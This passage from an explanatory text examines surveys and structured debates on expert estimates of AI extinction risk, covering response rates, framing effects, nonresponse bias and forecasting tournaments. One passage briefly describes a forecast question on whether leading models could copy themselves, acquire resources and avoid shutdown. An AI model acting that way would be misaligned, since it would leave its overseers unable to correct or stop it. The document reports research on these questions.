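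Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the May statement but not the March pause letter. The company later came closer to the concern behind the letter. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase, and that the world lacked tools for deliberately pacing the acceleration. That summer, employees of several AI companies issued their own statement about slowing AI. Asked about the mood behind it, Krueger guessed that for many people it was "just a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

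## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2016 to 2023

The 2023 statements showed that hundreds of experts would sign a warning, but not how widely AI researchers shared their worry. Polls before 2014 relied heavily on people at specialist conferences. From 2016, survey teams wrote to thousands of researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences, regardless of their views about the future. Also in 2016, a much smaller poll led to a public dispute about what such surveys measure.

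### A poll about dates

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics who had signed the Puerto Rico letter, put one question to 193 fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society honours for sustained contributions to the field. He quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), none of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

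Etzioni reported the poll that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5% of the fellows who answered saw no foreseeable danger.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about danger. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about superintelligence, had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe pointed out that the same answers could have produced the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They preferred Müller and Bostrom's poll, which had asked about outcomes. More than half of the most-cited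 authors who replied to that poll gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome, but only 29 had replied.

How worried someone should be about superintelligence depends on when it will arrive, how likely it is to do harm and how long it would take to make it safe. A researcher might expect it in 2070, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think the safety work will take 50 years. They would have good reason to want that work to start now, but Etzioni's method would class them as unworried. Another researcher might expect superintelligence in 2030 but not worry because they think it will be harmless. Of his four options, only "never" is good evidence about concern, since the 20 fellows who chose it were presumably not worried about superintelligence.

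In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that he had supplied some. Dafoe agreed that data was needed, and had already helped run a larger survey in May and June.

### How AI Impacts chose and invited researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led that survey and repeated it with different colleagues in 2022 and 2023. The sampling frame in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) was everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, because it had agreed to share the addresses with another survey.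 In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

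For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, leaving 18,459 people who could have replied. The invitations described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. After payment clearly raised the response rate in a trial, the team offered everyone $50 and sent at least four reminders.

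Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Grace and colleagues often randomly assigned one of two or more versions of a question, to measure how framing affected the answers.

The dates in the table are calculated from three points that each respondent gave, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average probability reached 50%. So 2047 is not a year that a typical researcher named. In 2023 the team treated an answer of "never" as 100 million years, whereas Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out of their medians.

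### Two dates for almost the same event

In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task. In 2023 the surveyors instead asked some respondents about "full automation of labour", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put high-level machine intelligence in 2047 and full automation in 2116, 69 years later.

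The 2016 survey also showed this gap. People who estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years gave a median of 10%, while the median for full automation of labour over the same period was 0.01%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents also expected machines to do every task sooner than the job of an AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before answering about full automation, people considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Also, only people asked about high-level machine intelligence had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

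A smaller change to the question also moved the dates. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Anyone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both. In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years.

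Writers can correctly cite the survey as showing that experts expect human-level AI within a few decades, using the 2047 date, or next century, using the 2116 date. An honest summary would give both dates and add that respondents disagreed widely about each.

### Three headlines from one set of answers

All respondents in 2023 estimated how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most respondents also answered one of three questions more directly about extinction.

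| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same result, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
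| The same result, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row is a reason to doubt that these numbers are precise. People who considered only extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than people who considered extinction from any AI advance. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

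Respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in answer to the question in the second row. To see how the mean can be so much higher than the median, suppose ten invented respondents put the chance of extinction at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%, and the mean is 162 ÷ 10 = 16.2%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%.

From the same ten answers, a journalist could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, that researchers on average see a 16% chance, or that four in ten see a chance of at least 10%. If the most worried person changed their answer from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the other two figures would stay the same. The median best describes a typical respondent, and the mean shows the effect of a minority with high estimates. The share above a threshold depends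 on the threshold chosen, and because people often answer in round numbers, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give quite different results.

Many researchers gave estimates much lower or much higher than 5%, so these figures don't mean that they agree on a 5% risk. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

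It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. The question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well, so a headline about the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" is narrower than what respondents were asked. Grace later acknowledged that some people wrote in other dangers.

### What else the respondents wanted

In 2023, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, a higher share than for any other danger in the survey. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people and 71% for worsening inequality. Respondents rated how much concern each danger deserved, so their answers combine how likely and how bad they thought it would be.

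Respondents agreed most clearly about research. Seventy per cent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But the category was broad, much like the research that signatories had endorsed after Puerto Rico. The surveyors' examples included making systems easier to interpret and policy work on AI's public benefits, as well as work on existential risk.

Seven months after the pause letter, the surveyors also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, if the change affected every project equally. Thirty-five per cent preferred slower progress, but only 5% chose "much slower". Twenty-seven per cent preferred the current speed, and 39% preferred faster. The question does not measure support for the letter, because a person could favour a six-month pause and still answer "somewhat slower". But the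 answers suggest that in 2023 the letter's signatories did not represent the views of most of the field.

About 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. Many researchers held this view while putting the chance of catastrophe at a level that would be alarming in almost any other industry.

### How the forecasts have fared

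AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put a 50% chance on AI writing good high-school essays by 2026. Teachers were already dealing with such essays in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents in October 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

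In July 2024, nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Grace and colleagues noted this result in their 2025 paper. It was an early sign of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, though the contest's problems have known solutions, which made it an easier test than either of the two in the survey.

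Researchers' forecasts have erred in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that AI had met two of the 2016 survey's milestones by January 2022, while respondents' forecasts implied about four. But those two milestones were met earlier than respondents had expected. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, which respondents in 2016 had given a 50% chance of happening by late 2033. Even respondents in autumn 2019, months before the announcement, expected it around 2024.

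The forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 is still unresolved, but the date has not been stable. It moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The newer conferences in the sample do not explain the shift, because their authors gave similar answers. Claims about what AI researchers expect therefore need to include the date of the survey.

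Poor forecasts of dates also make the researchers' estimates of extinction risk less credible, though they do not show whether those estimates were too high or too low. AI researchers are experts on AI, but no one has much practice at predicting whether humanity will survive a new technology.

### How far the silent majority could move the result

In 2023, 85% of the people whom AI Impacts reached did not reply. Simple arithmetic shows the most that they could change. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold some view and *p* the share of everyone contacted who hold it. The respondents who hold the view make up *rs* of everyone contacted. If none of the others hold it, *p* equals *rs*. If all of them do, *p* equals *rs* plus the whole silent share, 1 − *r*. The true share must lie between these limits:

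*rs* ≤ *p* ≤ *rs* + (1 − *r*).

A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction. With a response rate of *r* = 0.15 and a share of respondents holding that view of *s* = 0.5, the share among everyone contacted is between 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% and 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%. The width of this range is always 1 − *r*, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. Surveyors can prove in this way that a majority holds a view only if more than half of the people they contact reply, and none of the surveys described here achieved that.

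These limits assume an extreme pattern of non-response that nobody expects. A more useful question is how much reply rates would have to differ to produce a particular error. Suppose only 25% of the researchers contacted would have put the risk at 5% or more. To make up half of the respondents, they would have to have replied at three times the rate of the others, for example 30% against 10%. That is possible, but it would require a strong link between people's opinions and their willingness to answer an email that did not mention risk.

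### The tests for bias

Grace and colleagues used public information on sex, region, career and citations to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women were about two-thirds as common among those who had responded as among those who had not, and people who worked in industry were about 61% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as everyone else contacted.

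Most of these differences matter little for the estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among people in both industry and academia. In the question on long-run outcomes, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often but gave higher estimates, so reaching more of them would have raised the result.

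This comparison is limited because it uses public information, such as citations and region, and can't account for people's opinions about extinction. Of two people with the same career, the one more worried about extinction may be more willing to spend 16 minutes on a survey about the future. The team therefore also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace added that respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

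That is good evidence that a rush of committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about people at the other end, who may have refused because they disliked the subject. One appendix table in the 2025 paper also needs correcting. It lists 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject, and 34% of those who had thought little about it, as seeing a risk above 10%. If those figures and the overall figure of 38% were all correct, almost nobody who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought would have seen such a risk.

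### The critics

Some of the sharpest complaints came from researchers invited to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, read the survey and declined to answer. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

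His second complaint is fair for the question about long-run outcomes. Someone who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall chance of disaster at 5% (0.5 × 0.1) but would answer 10% on the survey. But the three questions about extinction did not assume that the machines would exist, and the answers to them were as high or higher.

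Dietterich's refusal is more awkward for the surveyors, because it is an example of the bias they had tried to prevent. A vague invitation cannot stop people from leaving once they see the questions. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. Grace replied that they could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the danger was negligible, counting them would lower the share who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from 58% to 49%. The median would fall to just below 5%, but concern would still be widespread.

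Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He said that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and so drew attention away from more urgent problems. One version of the extinction question did specify a cause, loss of control, and it received the highest estimates. A more detailed scenario might have lowered the estimates, because each added detail makes it less probable, but the survey's results can't confirm this.

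Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to the pause letter's use of her work, ignored her survey invitation because she does not usually answer requests from strangers for more work. She suspected that busy, senior people were less likely to reply. The survey team's own comparison supports this, although seniority made little difference to the answers. She also noted that the sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI ethics. No test for nonresponse can address this, since the surveyors never contacted people who published only at those conferences. A claim about "AI researchers" based on these surveys therefore covers only people who published at a few technical venues.

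Other critics objected that AI Impacts had received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, some of whom had also supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace answered that such funding was easy to find, so she had little reason to please any funder, and that much of it was used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias. Readers can check the 2023 analysis themselves, because the team registered its plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers.

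In her October 2025 reply, Grace compared the 15% response rate with the 4% rate of a larger survey from University College London. She conceded that experts' predictions were inconsistent and unreliable, that nonresponse bias was hard to eliminate, and that her team could do more to measure it, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. If these extra respondents answered like everyone else, that would be stronger evidence against such bias than any comparison of citation counts. She also described an informal attempt in 2024 to ask people why they had refused. Only 12 replied, and two of them gave reasons related to their views on AI.

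Dietterich's remaining objection was that most respondents had probably not analyzed the risk carefully. Grace largely accepted this, but defended the survey as a response to the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried. A few hundred worried authors refute that claim, even if everyone who did not respond was unworried. Concluding that most of the field is worried also requires assuming that the views of those who did not respond were not very different.

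### Two surveys by other teams

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, together with people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they reported 524 replies from 3,030 people, a response rate of 17%. In their later paper on forecasts, they divided the same 524 replies by the 2,652 conference authors and got 20%. Response rates depend on whom the surveyors count as contacted.

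The median respondent in 2019 gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome, less than half the figure that AI Impacts found in each of its surveys. The question was nearly the same, although most respondents saw a less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence. The lower figure is evidence against the claim that researchers have consistently put the risk at 5%. The two teams found similar views on safety research, which 68% of respondents in 2019 thought should have a higher priority.

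Zhang and colleagues also asked about choices researchers face in their own work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Fifty-nine per cent supported reviewing research before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. These answers are more useful to a policymaker than a probability of extinction, because respondents know more about what they would refuse to do than about humanity's long-run future.

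The team also matched the forecasts of 49 people with the ones they gave in 2016. Over three years, this group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change could have been due to chance because the group was so small, but it is striking that these researchers did not expect such AI any sooner, despite rapid progress in that period.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who study natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. It received 327 replies from a target population of 6,323, about 5%, according to Grace and colleagues. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The share in the whole target population could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on how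 those who didn't reply would have answered.

The language researchers' result looks lower than the 58% of AI Impacts respondents who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the two are hard to compare. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might or might not call it "plausible". The language researchers also answered before ChatGPT was released, and their question was about decisions made by AI systems this century, while AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do everything.

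Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer some of the questions, and respondents greatly overestimated how many believed that simply making models larger would solve important practical problems. AI Impacts found a similar misjudgment in 2023, when 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, although the forecasts were spread over many decades. A researcher who tells a journalist what most people in the field think is usually making the same kind of guess.

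## Whether discussion brings disagreeing experts together, 2022 to 2026

Participants who issue a statement after a meeting may have agreed before they arrived, even though the statement suggests that they reached agreement through discussion. Surveys that question each person once, alone, cannot show whether discussion would change the answers. Between 2022 and 2026, three studies asked people to estimate the risk from AI, had them discuss it or hear others discuss it, and then asked them again.

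### The persuasion tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on who predicts events well, and the economist Ezra Karger ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters". Most superforecasters had earned that label through unusually accurate predictions in Tetlock's earlier contests, on questions such as who would win a foreign election. They had a good record over a year or two, but did not necessarily know much about AI.

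Tetlock's team recruited some participants through an open notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked volunteers for their views on existential risk. Readers of that forum are more likely than most specialists to have thought about human extinction, and probably more likely to worry about it.

The organisers could not reward anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, but they gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful, Karger said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then worked in separate teams and revised their numbers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and specialists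 had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the forecasts of other teams. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Specialists' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

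The gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates halved in percentage points but shrank much less as a ratio. Both groups' estimates fell, and the gap narrowed because the specialists started from a higher figure. The superforecasters' estimate would have risen if the specialists had persuaded them.

Karger did not put much weight on this convergence. The change is statistically significant on a common test, but that test treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments. News about AI safety could also have lowered the specialists' estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

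They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and overestimated how worried others were. But the difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially can agree with a sceptic about the next two years and still disagree completely about 2100. Karger similarly noted in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

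Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had assigned a probability of 21.4% to the scores that language models reached on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters would therefore have been more accurate about the pace of AI if they had moved towards the specialists' views. These results are weaker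 evidence about extinction, which also depends on what capable systems do and how people respond to them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Critics blamed the tournament's format for the lack of movement in participants' views. Participants had to cover many subjects at once, discussion faded in some teams, and one participant had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, limited to AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

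The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

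Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one video call with an opponent every fortnight, usually with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The institute paid everyone by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

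They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 | 4 |

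Another sceptic's estimate rose only because their first estimate contained a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so there is little evidence that they moved towards the other side.

Many participants changed their estimates, but often for reasons other than what their opponents had said. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because many more people were taking the danger seriously, "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety released a day before the project ended. If so, the statement helped lower at least one participant's estimate of extinction risk, because it suggested that people would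 act.

Scholars in other fields also report mixed results from working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they had not, while 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". Some said they had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. The participants in the AI study could not test this by experiment because their main question was about the year 2100.

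### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not understood each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments that side had made. Sceptics listed the concerns that nobody yet knew how to make AI pursue the right goals and that competition made companies careless. Worried participants listed the objections that killing every human is very hard and that most arguments for the danger are theoretical. This is fairly good evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding, although some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point.

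The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones. None explained most of the gap. The one that explained the largest share was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

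One typical pair shows why even this question would help so little. A sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The study combined their two forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, so the expected gap is

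0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6,

about one point less than before. The study's own measure, which uses logarithms, gives a reduction of about 5%. Most of that comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and Yael relaxes a little.

For each group, the most informative question, apart from one about economic growth by 2070, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. The median worried participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their own estimates at all. A list of eminent signatories may likewise impress mainly readers who already trust the people on it.

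Differences over the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work (the median sceptic gave this a 90% probability, and the median worried participant 88%). They also gave fairly similar chances of a bad outcome within 1,000 years, when "bad" included extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being.

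| When AI first causes one of these bad outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is the median for a separate question. The figures still show that the sceptics expected much of the danger to come later, partly because they thought societies would take a long time to adopt AI and robots would lag behind software. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some of the agreement comes from the broader definition of a bad outcome. Also, nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead.

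The last explanation was that the two sides reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If four things must all go wrong, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%. If four things must all go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The probabilities are invented and none looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' actual estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues based this explanation on their reading of the debates and did not test it directly, but it fits the finding that understanding the other side's arguments changed so little.

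The study was a hard test because the organisers chose people for their opposed and well-rehearsed views. Researchers with milder opinions might move more. Karger also wondered whether people in the tournament would have converged more if they had met in person.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the responses of the 89 people who completed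 both surveys.

Before the talk, these people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. Afterwards the average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The study also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the shift. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could jump by 20 points once a few people near the middle moved up one range.

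The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People rated their own expertise, and the fall in the bottom row comes from only two of them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might find human values easier to interpret, but two people are far too few to support that. The general pattern does agree with the institute's studies, in which people who had already thought hard about the subject changed their views little.

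Kestin and Soares caution that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title, that only about half of them completed both surveys, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. They also note that this was a single event with a single speaker. Other reasons for caution are that Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

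### Who comes and what the meeting does to them

The audience's mean before the talk was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. A meeting can end with unusual views for two reasons: selection, meaning who decides or is invited to come, and persuasion, meaning what happens to them there. The Harvard figures allow a rough separation:

56.9 − 16.2 = (50.5 − 16.2) + (56.9 − 50.5)
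40.7 = 34.3 + 6.4.

Of the 40.7 points between the researchers and the audience after the talk, 34.3, or 84%, were there before Soares said a word.

Selection explains only part of those 34.3 points. Kestin and Soares took their question from the researchers' survey but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption rules out the government action that had reassured some worried participants in 2023, so it probably raised the estimates. The researchers also typed in their own number, whereas the audience picked a range. And AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

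The form of a question can change people's estimates of small risks far more than any argument about AI did in these studies. When Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2%. The team then showed the same people the known probabilities of some very rare events and asked again, and the median dropped to one in 30 million.

Another question in the Harvard survey gives a cleaner comparison because it asked whether respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence, word for word. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. At Harvard, 93% of respondents agreed before the event and 96% after it, so 23 points of the final 26-point gap with voters existed before the event. The passage of time may explain some of those 23 points, but the different wording of the risk question cannot. In a 2024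 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed, so a random group from the same campus might have given a very different result.

### Reading a statement issued after a short meeting

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject, and the group's median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. The 2026 Singapore meeting lasted two days. If a meeting that short produced a joint estimate of how dangerous AI is, most of the participants would probably have agreed beforehand, in which case the estimate would mainly reflect who was invited.

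People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what to do, as with the Puerto Rico letter. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death. Karger suspected that both sides in the tournament would support many of the same policies, such as holding companies liable for harm done by AI, though the tournament had not tested this. These studies give no reason to doubt that the Singapore participants could have worked out their research priorities together.

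Meetings that include officials or other newcomers should be interpreted differently. At Harvard, the people who knew least changed their views most, after about an hour. An official who endorses a text after two days of talks may have changed their mind there. If so, the choice of speakers matters as much as the choice of guests. But like the signatures of ControlAI's parliamentarians, the official's endorsement adds little independent evidence about AI.

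Organisers could poll participants anonymously on the draft statement before the first session and again after the last, so that readers could tell whether agreement came from who was invited or from the discussion. Suppose 92% of participants support the statement at the end. If 88% supported it on arrival, they mostly agreed before the meeting. If only 55% did, many changed their minds during the meeting, and readers would want to know whether they were swayed by a good argument or by the wish to leave with a consensus.

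## International declarations and expert reports, 2023 to 2026

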